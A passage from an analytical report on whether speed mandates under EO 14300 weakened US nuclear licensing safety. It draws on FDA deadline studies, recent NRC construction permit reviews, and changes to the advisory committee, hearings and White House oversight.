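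In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result. Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had answered the 2008 article. They say the 2012 data also contain clear errors and the analysis leaves out obvious confounding variables. With cleaner data and more variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and safety problems. They too have a stake, since the FDA's reviews are in question. The sample includes so few withdrawals that reasonable choices about data and variables could produce either answer.

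Evidence from a different kind of deadline partly supports Carpenter. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and just before major holidays. Those drugs later had significantly more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. No law set these dates. The pattern fits regulators hurrying to meet their own production targets, so abolishing statutory deadlines would not eliminate the problem.

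The overall speed of a review may also matter. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* cites earlier work that linked shorter reviews of new drugs to more safety actions after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs on the FDA's expedited routes also have more safety actions. But some of those routes accept weaker evidence, so the speed of the review may not be the cause.

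I think the timing effect is well established, while the safety effect is probably real but could be small. Even a real safety effect would not show that the deadlines were a mistake, because earlier access to useful drugs may have outweighed the harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. They compared drugs with one another under the same deadlines, so their results don't show whether drugs as a whole became less safe after 1992.

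### How much weight the cases can bear

The nuclear cases are a biased sample because they are famous for something going wrong. If managers feel pressure over cost or schedule in 80 of every 100 decisions, and the pressure makes no difference, about 80% of the decisions that turn out badly will still show signs of it. Measuring the effect would require comparing those bad decisions with pressured decisions that turned out well, which accident investigators have no reason to look for.

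Of the nuclear cases, only Fermi 1 concerned a new licence. The others involved operating plants, where stopping to check something costs the owner money every day. A company waiting for a licence also loses money, but an unbuilt reactor can't hurt anyone during the review. That should make it easier to wait for evidence, unless the company has already started building.

None of the nuclear cases involved a published statutory deadline for a licence. At Davis-Besse the published date was for a safety inspection, and the trouble began when the agency allowed the inspection to be delayed. At Fukushima the company and the regulator were too slow. In both cases, the decision-makers gave too much weight to the cost of interrupting operations and should have acted sooner, so opponents of speed mandates can't simply cite these cases as evidence that haste is dangerous.

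The drug studies fill part of this gap, since they concern new approvals and a published deadline, and they include drugs that turned out to be safe. But they apply imperfectly to nuclear licensing. The FDA's experience may understate the danger, because its deadlines came with money for extra reviewers, whereas the NRC has had to speed up while losing staff. It may also overstate the danger, because a nuclear review involves years of contact between the company and a small group of specialists, and the company needs a further licence or a series of inspections before it can run the plant. Millions of people may take a new drug within a few years, which reveals mistakes that a handful of new reactors would not.

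### Warning signs

Because accidents are rare, an outsider has to look for signs of distortion in the decisions themselves. Any one of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, but several together would be much harder to explain that way.

- A senior official publicly promises an approval, or agrees to celebrate one, before the review is finished, as Strauss did with Fermi 1.
- The agency approves a design although its independent experts say that they lack the information to judge it, and it doesn't explain why it disagrees with them.
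- Reviewers have to prove that a design is dangerous before managers will let them hold it up.
- Staff drop a drafted order or a written objection, and the record shows no new evidence that would account for it.
- The written reasons for a decision appear months after the decision, or only once something has gone wrong.
- The agency accepts a promise of further study in place of a fix, with no date for the answer and no precautions in the meantime.
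- Approvals bunch up just before the deadline, while outside experts see fewer applications or see them later.
- Managers move people from the inspection of running plants to licence reviews that are about to fall behind.

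## Where the time saved since 2025 came from

Since the President's order, the NRC has issued construction permits for three commercial power plants: TerraPower's Kemmerer in Wyoming, the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) Clinch River in Tennessee, and Long Mott in Texas, where the chemical company Dow would run reactors made by X-energy. The staff finished each safety review in 18 months or less. Whether this speed reduced safety assurance depends on how the staff achieved it.

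### Six ways to shorten a review

| Way of saving time | Example | Effect on safety assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing waiting and duplication | The hearing runs alongside the technical review | Usually none |
| Starting the clock later | The company settles a technical question in a topical report before it applies | None, but the review looks shorter than it was |
| Adding staff | Twice as many engineers work for half as long | None for this review, though other work may lose people |
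| Relying on others' work | Staff accept test results that another agency has examined | Depends on how good that work was and whether the staff can check it |
| Postponing questions | Staff leave a matter for the operating licence | Small if the answer can still change the plant, large if it can't |
| Analysing less | Staff skip a calculation | A loss, unless the calculation was useless |

Comparing the months a review took with the staff hours it used gives a first clue to how time was saved. If only the months fell, the staff did about the same work with more people or less waiting. If the hours fell too, someone else had already done part of the work, part of it was unnecessary, or needed work was left undone.

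The main dates of the three reviews come from NRC documents and trade reports.

| | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | One sodium-cooled reactor, 345 MW | One water-cooled reactor, 300 MW | Four gas-cooled reactors, 80 MW each |
| Complete application | March 2024 | 20 May 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
| NRC accepts it | May 2024 | 9 July 2025 | 12 May 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | End of November 2025 | 25 June 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
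| Permit | March 2026 | Late September 2026 | About 10 November 2026 |
| Acceptance to safety evaluation | 18 months | Under 12 months | Under 18 months |
| Acceptance to permit | Over 21 months | 14 months | 18 months |

The NRC's headline review times have different end points. Kemmerer's 18 months end at the staff's safety evaluation, while Clinch River's 14 months and Long Mott's 18 run to the permit. EO 14300 limits the time to a final decision, and Kemmerer exceeded that limit by at least three months, although its review began a year before the order.

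About three months passed between the safety evaluation and the permit at Kemmerer and Clinch River, compared with under two weeks at Long Mott. The engineers had already finished their analysis, so shortening the gap did not affect it. The effect on the mandatory hearing is less clear. Rivera-Varona (2026) reports in *Weekly Information Report* that the NRC staff ran the Clinch River hearing themselves. About 80 members of the public attended, and they could ask questions or comment after a staff presentation. Because the hearing exists to examine the staff's work, it is a weaker check if the staff conduct it.

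### Kemmerer

The NRC first planned to finish Kemmerer's safety review in August 2026. In February 2025, three months before the President's order, it reported that the staff had completed a draft safety evaluation a month early. It then moved the target to June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). After the order, the agency moved the target to the end of 2025, and the staff finished a month before that. Two of the nine months saved therefore came before the order and seven after it.

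Nearly all of the nine months saved came from the second half of the review. The staff wrote the draft in about nine months instead of the planned ten. The original schedule then allowed about 17 months to turn the draft into a final evaluation, but they took nine or ten. In that stage the staff settle open questions, the ACRS gives its view, and managers and lawyers check the text. Seventeen months was generous, and some of it was surely waiting time. But FDA staff said their own deadlines forced them to rush the end of the review.

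Kemmerer's record has some signs of hurry. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards met on 5 and 6 November 2025. *Draft Safety Evaluations for the Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (Sutton, 2025) records that an NRC project manager sent the committee draft chapters of the safety evaluation on 3 November. Senior managers had not yet reviewed the chapters and the agency's lawyers had given them only a preliminary reading, so the text could still change. The committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* for Kemmerer describes a review of the application and "selected portions" of the staff's evaluation. A subcommittee had already studied the project, but two days is still very little time to read the staff's reasoning on a kind of reactor that the NRC had never licensed for commercial use.

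By the NRC's count, the Kemmerer review cost 11% less than planned. It took two-thirds of the planned time, so monthly effort was about a third higher than the plan assumed. Most of the time saved therefore came from more people working at once and from less waiting, with only a modest cut in the work itself. Because the NRC was losing staff at the time, some of those people must have come from other jobs.

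In *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor*, the Union of Concerned Scientists blames political pressure from Congress and the White House for a curtailed review. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said the staff could only have finished so quickly by "sweeping difficult safety issues under the rug", according to Common Dreams. Wyoming Public Media (2025) reports that he also objected to the reactor itself because its sodium coolant can catch fire.

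Sodium can burn no matter how long the review lasts, so that hazard isn't evidence of haste. Lyman's objection about containment is harder to dismiss. Most American reactors stand inside a thick, sealed structure that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. TerraPower's design instead relies on what the company calls functional containment, a series of barriers closer to the fuel. The NRC staff postponed their final judgement on whether these barriers are good enough because the design was still preliminary. Lyman argued that the company could not practically add a containment structure once it had started building.

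The NRC has mostly answered its critics in general terms. The staff found "no safety aspects that would preclude issuing the construction permit" (NRC, 2025), and when the commissioners authorised the permit, their chairman described the review as rigorous and independent (NRC, 2026). Neither statement addresses containment. But the staff do have a reasonable reply, because nine more months of review would not have finished TerraPower's containment design, and they would probably have postponed the question on the old schedule too.

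I think Lyman is right about the danger of postponing this question but hasn't shown that the deadline caused the postponement. The two-step licensing route allowed the same thing at Fermi 1. Justice Douglas warned in that case that regulators find it hard to ignore money already spent, and his warning applies here.

### Clinch River

TVA, a federally owned power company, plans to build a BWRX-300 at Clinch River. GE Vernova Hitachi designed this reactor so that water circulates through the core without pumps.

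Extra staff can't explain the time saved on the Clinch River review. Vivanco, the NRC's lead project manager for the review, told TVA on 18 June 2026 in *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2026) that the final safety evaluation would arrive in June instead of November. The staff also cut their estimate for the whole job, up to the issue of the permit, by 34%, from 25,000 hours to 16,500. The time to the permit fell by only 22%, from 18 months to 14, so the staff worked fewer hours a month than they had planned.

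Vivanco attributes the time saved to streamlined processes, frequent contact with TVA and fewer "redundant activities", but doesn't say which activities were redundant. Other records suggest where some of the 8,500 hours went.

Much of the work was already complete. TVA held an early site permit, for which the NRC staff had finished their safety evaluation in 2019. The average early site permit took the agency about 29,000 hours, far more than the Clinch River construction permit. Between 2021 and 2023, the NRC also approved topical reports on the designers' methods for isolating the reactor, protecting the containment and controlling the chain reaction. The BWRX-300 draws on the design and licensing of the ESBWR, the subject of the 109-month review, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). If the site review took the average number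 of hours, it and the construction permit together took about 45,600, almost exactly the number on which the NRC based its fee cap for a construction permit.

The Clinch River application was also good. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026) credits the application's detail and the early topical reports with making the review efficient.

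The first estimate may also have been too high. *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update* (Kock and Bowman, 2025) reports that when NRC managers analysed their data on operating reactors, they found that schedules and estimates still had "conservatisms built into them". If estimates for new-reactor reviews were conservative in the same way, some of the hours counted as saved would never have been needed.

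These explanations are all harmless, and together they may account for most of the time saved. But nobody outside the NRC can say how many hours each one explains, or rule out that the staff also reviewed some things less closely.

The number of RAIs used to give outsiders some idea of how hard reviewers had questioned the company. It is a poorer guide now because the NRC has shifted towards audits and requests for confirmatory information, in which reviewers ask the company to confirm something they believe they already know. Kock and Bowman rightly describe these requests as quicker and cheaper than RAIs. But an RAI puts the reviewer's question and the company's answer on the record, whereas an audit may leave only a summary. A low RAI count can mean that the application was excellent, that the reviewers asked their questions in person, or that they asked very little.

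### What Clinch River's reviewers left for later

The ACRS supported the permit but named several matters that TVA must settle before the reactor can run. The last column of the table estimates how hard it would be to act on a bad answer. The committee doesn't give such an estimate.

| Open question | When the answer should come | Difficulty of a change by then |
|---|---|---|
| Is the natural flow of water stable at start-up and low power? | Tests on the first reactor of the design | Moderate, since limits on operation might be enough |
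| Will the interlocks stop the plant from shutting off more than one passive cooling train at once? | Operating licence application | Probably low |
| What removes heat and pressure if all three trains fail? | Operating licence application | Higher, since it might need new equipment |
| Is a new type of steel-and-concrete wall strong enough? | Further review at the operating licence stage | Very high, since the walls will be standing |

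The three cooling trains make up the isolation condenser system, which carries heat from the reactor to pools of water. The BWRX-300 has no safety valves to relieve excess pressure, so this system must do that too. TVA's application did not describe the physical interlocks, but the company explained them at a subcommittee meeting in April 2026 and promised to include them in the final safety analysis. The committee thought it highly unlikely that all three trains would fail together, but noted that an unexamined interaction had disabled the same kind of system at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1.

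Postponing the stability question has almost no downside, because few reactors have run on natural circulation and paper review would not produce the missing data. A BWRX-300 is under construction at Darlington in Ontario, and TVA hasn't announced a date for starting its own, so the Canadian reactor will probably provide the data first.

The walls are more troubling. The AP1000's reviewers spent about two years on a structure of concrete between steel plates, and Westinghouse strengthened it as a result. The BWRX-300's reactor building and containment use a related form of construction that nobody has used in a plant before. The committee wants more review of it "when sufficient information is available at the OL [operating licence] stage", but TVA may have built most of it by then. TVA can give the NRC the information earlier, and inspectors will watch the construction, but the NRC made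 its permit decision before either happened.

The staff have also not finished reviewing GE Vernova Hitachi's Safety Strategy, a report that sets out the method behind the whole design. The method requires several independent layers of protection, so that the plant can survive the complete failure of any one system. The ACRS likes the method and called it integral to the safety case, but accepted the staff's view that they could finish their review after the permit. The main unresolved conflict is that the Safety Strategy handles fairly common upsets differently from existing NRC rules. If the staff reject that approach, TVA will have to redo some analysis and perhaps change some equipment.

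The final steps took less than a month. The staff issued an advance version of the safety evaluation on 29 May, the ACRS met on 3 and 4 June and sent its letter on 20 June, and the final evaluation came out on 25 June. The five days between the letter and the final evaluation were too few to resolve a serious objection. But the committee had already held subcommittee meetings in August 2025 and April 2026, and the staff could have taken longer because the original target was still five months away. In the drug studies, by contrast, approvals bunched just before the deadline.

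### The same reactor in Canada

Canada's review of the BWRX-300 at Darlington provides a rough check on the American review. Ontario Power Generation applied for a licence to construct in October 2022, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission granted it in April 2025, about 29 months later. TVA received its permit 16 months after submitting its complete application. The comparison is fairly close because both companies already had site approval and still need a separate licence to run the reactor.

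The NRC took half as long, but it had a head start. It had agreed to cooperate with the Canadian regulator in 2019, and the two had jointly examined parts of the BWRX-300. The Canadian decision came three months before the NRC accepted TVA's application, so American reviewers began with a design that another regulator had already questioned and a vendor that had experience answering those questions.

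For the same reason, the two approvals aren't independent evidence that the design is safe. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each regulator working alone would miss a particular flaw 1 time in 5. Both would miss it 1 time in 25 if they worked separately, but 1 time in 5 if the second relied entirely on the first. The real arrangement is somewhere in between, since the NRC did its own evaluation and applied its own rules.

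The Canadian licence also offers a safer way to postpone questions. It includes hold points, which are stages of construction that the company may not begin until the regulator has accepted further information. A hold point before the reactor building goes up would protect against discovering a problem with its walls after they are built. The American route relies more on the company's reluctance to build something it might not be allowed to run.

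### Long Mott

Long Mott was the hardest test of the 18-month schedule. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the NRC had never before approved a plant with several advanced reactors, a core made of fuel pebbles, or a design that refuels while running. Long Mott also lacked the early site permit and familiar type of reactor that TVA had.

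The NRC had set the 18-month schedule by June 2025, so the staff planned this review around the mandate from the start, as they did with Clinch River's but not Kemmerer's. They completed the draft safety evaluation in February 2026, as planned, and the final one in October. The NRC issued the permit about two days before the 18 months ran out. One approval this close to the limit doesn't establish a pattern, particularly since everyone had been aiming for that date. If the next several permits also come in the final week, that would look more like the FDA's experience.

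Part of the saving came from a shorter environmental review. The staff wrote a full environmental impact statement for Kemmerer, but for Long Mott they wrote an environmental assessment, a briefer document for projects without significant effects, and published it six weeks early. Kock and Bowman explain that when the regulations call for the longer document but the staff expect no significant impact, the staff seek an exemption to write the shorter one. The shorter review does involve less analysis, but this has little bearing on the chance of a reactor accident, which the safety review covers.

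X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, said the permit had come earlier than expected, and credited the NRC's work and the reforms Congress had required over the previous six years. An applicant has good reason to be polite about its regulator, so the credit he gave to Congress's reforms is more notable than his praise for the NRC.

Dow hasn't decided whether to build the plant. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and construction could begin later this decade. TVA's project also has no start date, so two of the three permits went to companies that weren't ready to use them. The early permits still have some value because both companies can now order long-lead parts and prepare their operating licence applications with more confidence. But six more months of review would probably not have delayed either reactor by six months, so the usual argument against waiting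 is weak in these two cases.

### The graded review method

On 1 October 2025 the NRC began using a graded review method, in which staff match their effort on a request to its importance to safety. The method covers licence amendments, exemptions and similar requests for operating reactors. It does not cover power uprates, licence renewals or the three construction permits, so it explains none of the time saved on those.

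Managers decide how deeply to review each request based on how far it would change the plant's approved design, how complex it is, how much it affects risk or safety margins, and whether it follows a precedent or method the NRC has already approved. Suppose a company wants to test a pump less often, using a calculation the agency has accepted at three similar plants. Reviewers can skip checking the calculation from first principles, but they still have to find that the change meets the regulations, which requires confirming that this plant resembles the other three. If they check the resemblance only briefly, they could miss a small difference between the plants.

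The NRC reported that the method saved 500 hours on two applications, 320 on one and 180 on the other. These were reductions in estimated hours when managers tried the method out, so they don't show that reviewers finished the work in less time or reached the same findings. NRC documents list the procedure as non-public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the grading is sensible.

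The NRC's approach of choosing which parts of a review to cut according to risk is sound. But its managers also use a cruder method, aiming to set most schedules and resource estimates at least 15% below the past average for similar work. Reviews of ordinary licence amendments became 15% shorter and took 18% fewer hours between 2023 and 2025, so meeting the new target would require roughly the same reduction again. The target applies whether or not 15% of a review is waste. If managers kept updating the average and cutting it by 15%, the allowance would fall to 61% of its starting level after three rounds and 44% after five. Nobody at the NRC has proposed going that far, but the target doesn't specify when the cuts should stop.

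### Test data from other departments

The last of these changes had not taken effect when the NRC issued the first two permits. On 22 October 2026, the agency completed the rule on reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Both departments can let companies run demonstration reactors without an NRC licence.

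NRC rules already require the designer of a new type of reactor to show that its safety features work, through analysis, tests, operating experience or a prototype. Under the new rule, a company can cite the earlier authorisation as part of that evidence. NRC staff may not have to repeat an analysis that the other department has already reviewed, or ask for a second test of the same thing.

Under the rule, an applicant with an earlier authorisation still needs a licence. The applicant must identify which NRC requirements the authorisation satisfies and how. It must also explain any differences in the design, the site, the hazards and the assumptions behind the safety case, and show that the changed plant still meets the rules. EO 14300 had gone further, directing the NRC to consider only new risks and not to revisit those the other departments had addressed. In practice, much depends on how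 often NRC staff feel free to ask whether the other department addressed a risk properly. The Department of Energy both promotes nuclear power and authorises these reactors, the same conflict that led Congress to break up the AEC.

A demonstration reactor can expose a mistake in the physics within weeks, but even an excellent demonstration provides much less evidence about rare failures, or about parts that wear out over decades in a commercial plant. If a safety valve opens in all of 100 tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3% of the time. A risk assessment might assume one failure in 1,000 attempts, and supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

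Valar Atomics, a start-up developing gas-cooled reactors, may be among the first to use the new route. Its first test reactor is running under the Department of Energy's authorisation, and it plans to seek an NRC licence for the technology. Rivera-Varona reports that the company has offered to let NRC staff observe the department's review of its second test reactor. Observing it would take staff time before any application arrives, and that time would not count towards the 18 months. It would also give the NRC reviewers first-hand knowledge of what the department had checked.

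## Whether the independent checks still work

Outsiders can't tell how much analysis the NRC staff left out of a faster review, so they depend on people who can see the staff's work and are free to object to it. The 2026 reforms affect nearly all of these people, some of whom always had more power than others to stop a bad decision.

| Check | What it can do | What is changing |
|---|---|---|
| ACRS | Advise the commissioners in a public letter | Fewer subjects from February 2027, unless objections halt the rule |
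| Contested hearing | Rule on a challenger's specific objection | Earlier start, with a target date for finishing |
| Mandatory hearing | Examine an application even if nobody objects | Moves from the end of the staff's review to the early stages |
| Commissioners | Grant or refuse a licence by majority vote | The White House reviews their rules, and the President fired a commissioner in 2025 |
| Inspector general | Investigate a decision afterwards | Proposed budget cut of 24% |

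### The expert committee

The ACRS has never been able to veto a reactor. The commissioners appoint its members and may ignore its advice. But the committee reports to them without going through the staff, and the commissioners would find it awkward to approve a reactor against its published advice.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that cuts the committee's duties to the minimum in the Atomic Energy Act, as EO 14300 required. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors that welcomes the change, describes the main effects:

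- The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85.
- It will need the Commission's approval to start a general study of its own.
- It will stop reviewing the NRC's whole safety research programme every three years.
- Its reports on reactors must keep to equipment and structures that matter for safety, which excludes subjects such as physical security and emergency planning outside the plant.

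The committee must still report on new reactors and proposed safety standards, so the rule wouldn't have kept it from reviewing NuScale's emergency cooling or the walls at Clinch River.

Calls to narrow the committee's work predate the President's order. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) urged the Commission to direct the committee towards new and safety-significant issues, and urged the committee to merge meetings that covered the same ground. NuScale's first review supports this advice, since the committee did some of its best work there after partly giving up its chapter-by-chapter method. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule concentrates the committee's expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

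The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports the rule, saying that it reflects the committee's mission. His statement appeared in the NRC's press release, and the commissioners appoint the committee's members, so it isn't quite an independent endorsement. The committee's recent work is better evidence. Its February 2026 minutes show that it was already concentrating on its statutory duties, and four months later it still identified several unresolved safety questions in a letter on Clinch River.

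Dropping the committee's reviews of licence renewals would save little work. The NRC estimates the savings per renewal at $23,000 of travel and 87.5 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person. All 85 renewals total about 7,400 hours, compared with 73,100 hours for the research reviews. Gayed calls the renewal reviews a bottleneck, but any large gain from dropping them must come from not having to wait for the committee's meetings.

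At the NRC's full hourly rate, the 85 reviews would cost about $4.5 million including travel. In the earlier example, a serious flaw added 1 in 100,000 to a reactor's yearly chance of core damage. Fixing such a flaw for the 20 years of a renewed licence would be worth about $2.7 million, counting radiation deaths and a $10 billion clean-up. The committee would need to find only two such flaws in 85 renewals to justify the cost. It might not find even one, because the staff review the same applications first. But an old plant can be dangerous without being novel, as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse showed.

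The limit on self-initiated studies is more worrying than the loss of renewals. If the commissioners would rather not hear about a problem that affects many plants, they could decline to let the committee study it. Needing their permission makes the committee a weaker check on the commissioners, even if they nearly always give it.

The order's test for what deserves the committee's attention, "truly novel or noteworthy", could also exclude too much. The committee asked about all three cooling trains failing together at Clinch River partly because of the 15-year-old accident at Fukushima. That question would probably still count as noteworthy, but only if whoever applies the test remembers the accident.

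It is too early to say whether adverse comments will halt the rule. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal and becomes law automatically unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments". The comment period runs until 17 December 2026, and the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC withdraws it.

Such comments sometimes work. In January the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed an earlier direct final rule but withdrew part of it. Objections also delayed its plan to end the requirement that designers assess aircraft impacts, an issue that led Westinghouse to change the AP1000's shield building. The delay was only a year. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that a new version in April set the requirement to expire in April 2027, unless the NRC extends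 it by up to five years after asking for public comment.

### Contested hearings

The contested hearing is the only check that an outsider can start. Hearings often took years before the October 2026 rule, which sorts them into standard, focused and expedited tracks by the complexity of the application. Newsroom America reports that the NRC aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, and that it must announce a target completion date at the start.

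The judges are still independent of the reviewing staff, and applicants must still meet the same standards. The main change is that a hearing will begin soon after the judges admit an objection, called a contention, before the staff finish reviewing the application.

Early hearings can help challengers. If the judges find a real weakness in month ten, the company can still change the design cheaply and the staff can still take the ruling into account. By the end of the review, the company has ordered parts and there is pressure to grant the licence. Justice Douglas warned in the Fermi 1 case that momentum favours an applicant who has already spent millions, which is a good argument for holding hearings early.

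But challengers will have less to work with, because the staff's safety evaluation, often the best guide to a reactor's weak points, won't exist when they need it. At Clinch River, the staff issued an advance version more than ten months after accepting the application. Under the new timetable, a group contesting a similar permit might have to argue most of its case before seeing the evaluation. Challengers already had to base their first objections on the application, so the new difficulty is proving those objections early.

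The NRC's March proposal would also limit discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents, because more of the relevant information is now available online. It would set a date for closing the record, after which new objections would face a stricter test, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The law firm expected lower costs overall but more work at the beginning. That early work would be easier for a state government with engineers on staff than for a local group that has to raise money for an expert.

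The same proposal offered some protection. Pillsbury explains that it allowed up to two evidentiary hearings on admitted contentions, so the second could address what the staff learned after the first. How well this works will depend on how the judges treat an objection that nobody could have raised earlier. If the safety evaluation reveals a new problem in month 16 and the judges refuse to consider it because the record closed in month 12, the schedule will have removed a safety check.

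Early hearings also leave less time for the review, because some staff have to prepare testimony in month eight. Those staff may have to defend a view they haven't finished forming. Nobody knows yet how serious this is, because no case has gone through the new system. The rule applies only to hearing opportunities that open after it takes effect, about 30 days after its publication in November.

### The mandatory hearing and licence renewals

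In June 2026, the NRC announced a policy that moves the mandatory hearing from the end of the staff's review to the early stages, when the agency thinks public input is most useful (Exchange Monitor, 2026). The policy covers applications already under review. A companion rule removed the regulations that called for specific environmental findings, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

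The staff can learn what worries local people from a hearing held before they do their review, but such a hearing can't serve its old purpose of checking that review. Judging by the AP1000 and NuScale reviews, where hearings uncovered none of the main safety problems, the loss is probably small as long as the ACRS still reads the staff's evaluation of each new reactor.

The committee won't review licence renewals if its new rule takes effect. The NRC has also sped up some renewals by writing a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement. Nieh acknowledged in May that the shorter document comes without a public meeting or a comment period on the draft, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). He said people who object to the environmental review can use the contested hearing. Each change is defensible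 for a plant that has run well for 40 years, but together they leave the contested hearing as the main outside check on a renewal, and it works only if somebody can afford to bring a case.

### White House review of the rules

The NRC's commissioners used to write their own rules without asking the White House. In February 2025 the President ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulatory actions for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). The order applies to rules, not individual licences, but the rules determine what an applicant has to prove. A change the White House makes to a rule could therefore affect every later licence review.

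The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026) is the transcript of a hearing on 13 May at which all five commissioners testified. Nieh said that OIRA reviews each draft before the public sees it. He said its comments had mostly concerned how the NRC explained the need for a rule and calculated the costs and benefits, and that the technical content was "largely intact". "Largely" leaves open the possibility that some technical content changed. The NRC could remove the doubt by publishing each draft it sends to the White House alongside the version that comes back.

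Less of the process is public than before. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the commissioners no longer vote publicly on rules, either before or after OIRA sees them. Nieh confirmed this, said government-wide practice treats the votes as part of internal deliberation, and agreed to give the committee a list. Even the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards prepared its advice on the rewrite of the reactor licensing rules partly in closed sessions, according to its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), although it also discussed the rule at a public meeting in July.

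Whitehouse also asked about a three-member steering committee that manages the rules required by EO 14300. Two members are the NRC's most senior manager and its general counsel, and the third is on loan from outside the agency. No commissioner attends its meetings. Nieh did not say whom the committee reports to, but he described it as temporary project management and said there was "no shadow commission" because the commissioners can reject whatever it recommends.

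The worry about outside staff extends beyond the steering committee. EO 14300 required the NRC to reorganise in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the President's cost-cutting initiative. By July 2025 a technology executive from DOGE held a senior post at the NRC, according to Axios. The public record doesn't show whether outside staff have influenced a technical judgement.

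### Short comment periods

Public comment should catch some of the mistakes that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. In a normal year the NRC works on three to six rules, each taking five to seven years. In May 2026 it had 33 in progress and hoped to finish many within two years. PRIA's *NRC Speeds Up Fights Over Nuclear Plant Licenses* (2026) notes that the public had until 2 April to comment on the contested-hearing proposal of 3 March. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, eight proposed rules had comment periods in July and August. Few people outside the industry can judge a reactor safety rule, so largely the same people have to read all eight.

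Nieh told reporters in May, "We are not rushing our work," and argued that much of the technical basis had been in development for more than a decade. He also admitted that some final rules would miss the President's deadline because of the comments and the OIRA review. The delay supports his denial, since an agency that cared only about the deadline would have met it. But he was talking about rules, so his answer doesn't show whether licence reviews are rushed.

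The comments have had some effect. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC received 136 submissions on its proposal to let companies use test data from other departments, and clarified in response that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement.

### What commissioners and former chairs say

At the May hearing, the commissioners disagreed about how freely they and their staff can use their own judgment. Bradley Crowell said that commissioners now think twice before speaking "for fear of being fired", and that this affects the staff too. Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that the agency may be "at risk of allowing schedule pressure to drive outcomes". Nieh was much more confident. He said that before major votes he invites technical staff to his office and asks whether they see things differently, and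 he finds that they aren't shy.

These accounts can all be true. An engineer may speak freely to a friendly chairman and still hesitate to write down an objection that could reach the White House. A written objection matters more than a spoken one because it stays on record after the chairman leaves and lets outsiders check how managers answered it. The disputes over the AP1000's walls and NuScale's boron are public only because John Ma and Shanlai Lu put their views in writing.

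The commissioners did show some independence at the hearing. EO 14300 had directed the NRC not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already addressed when authorising a reactor. When Senator Alex Padilla asked about this, all five commissioners said they would still review such a risk if they thought the other department had not investigated it sufficiently.

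Whitehouse, one of the harshest critics of the administration's treatment of the NRC, said the worst of the turbulence had subsided now that the Commission was full again. But he objected to cutting the inspector general's budget by a quarter. The inspector general's office produced the critical report on Davis-Besse, and the cut would leave it with fewer people to investigate a similar decision.

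Several former leaders of the NRC were alarmed by the President's order at the outset. Stephen Burns, who chaired the agency from 2015 to 2017, called it an "intrusion on the historic independence of the agency", according to *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation* (Behr, 2025). Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, expected it to "crater" public confidence. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former commissioner who now works as a lawyer, disagreed because the NRC would still make the final decisions on safety. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute pointed out that the order didn't lower the safety threshold.

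A year later Burns was still concerned but more specific. In QOSHE's *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), he grants that several of the reforms follow laws that both parties supported. But he objects that the order seems mainly intended to cut regulation and speed up licences, while also suggesting a smaller NRC.

Some people in the industry share the worry, even though faster licences are in their interest. In July 2025 nearly a dozen industry officials and NRC experts told Axios that public confidence could collapse if people believed politics counted for more than expertise. One anonymous source said companies were "scared out of their minds" that the chaos would delay their projects and discredit their designs. An NRC spokesman replied that the agency was "cutting red tape, not corners". The fear of delay looks exaggerated now that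 the NRC has issued three construction permits on or ahead of schedule. The fear about public confidence could still prove right, because an accident at a reactor approved in this period would make any shortcuts look reckless.

### Pressure and changed decisions

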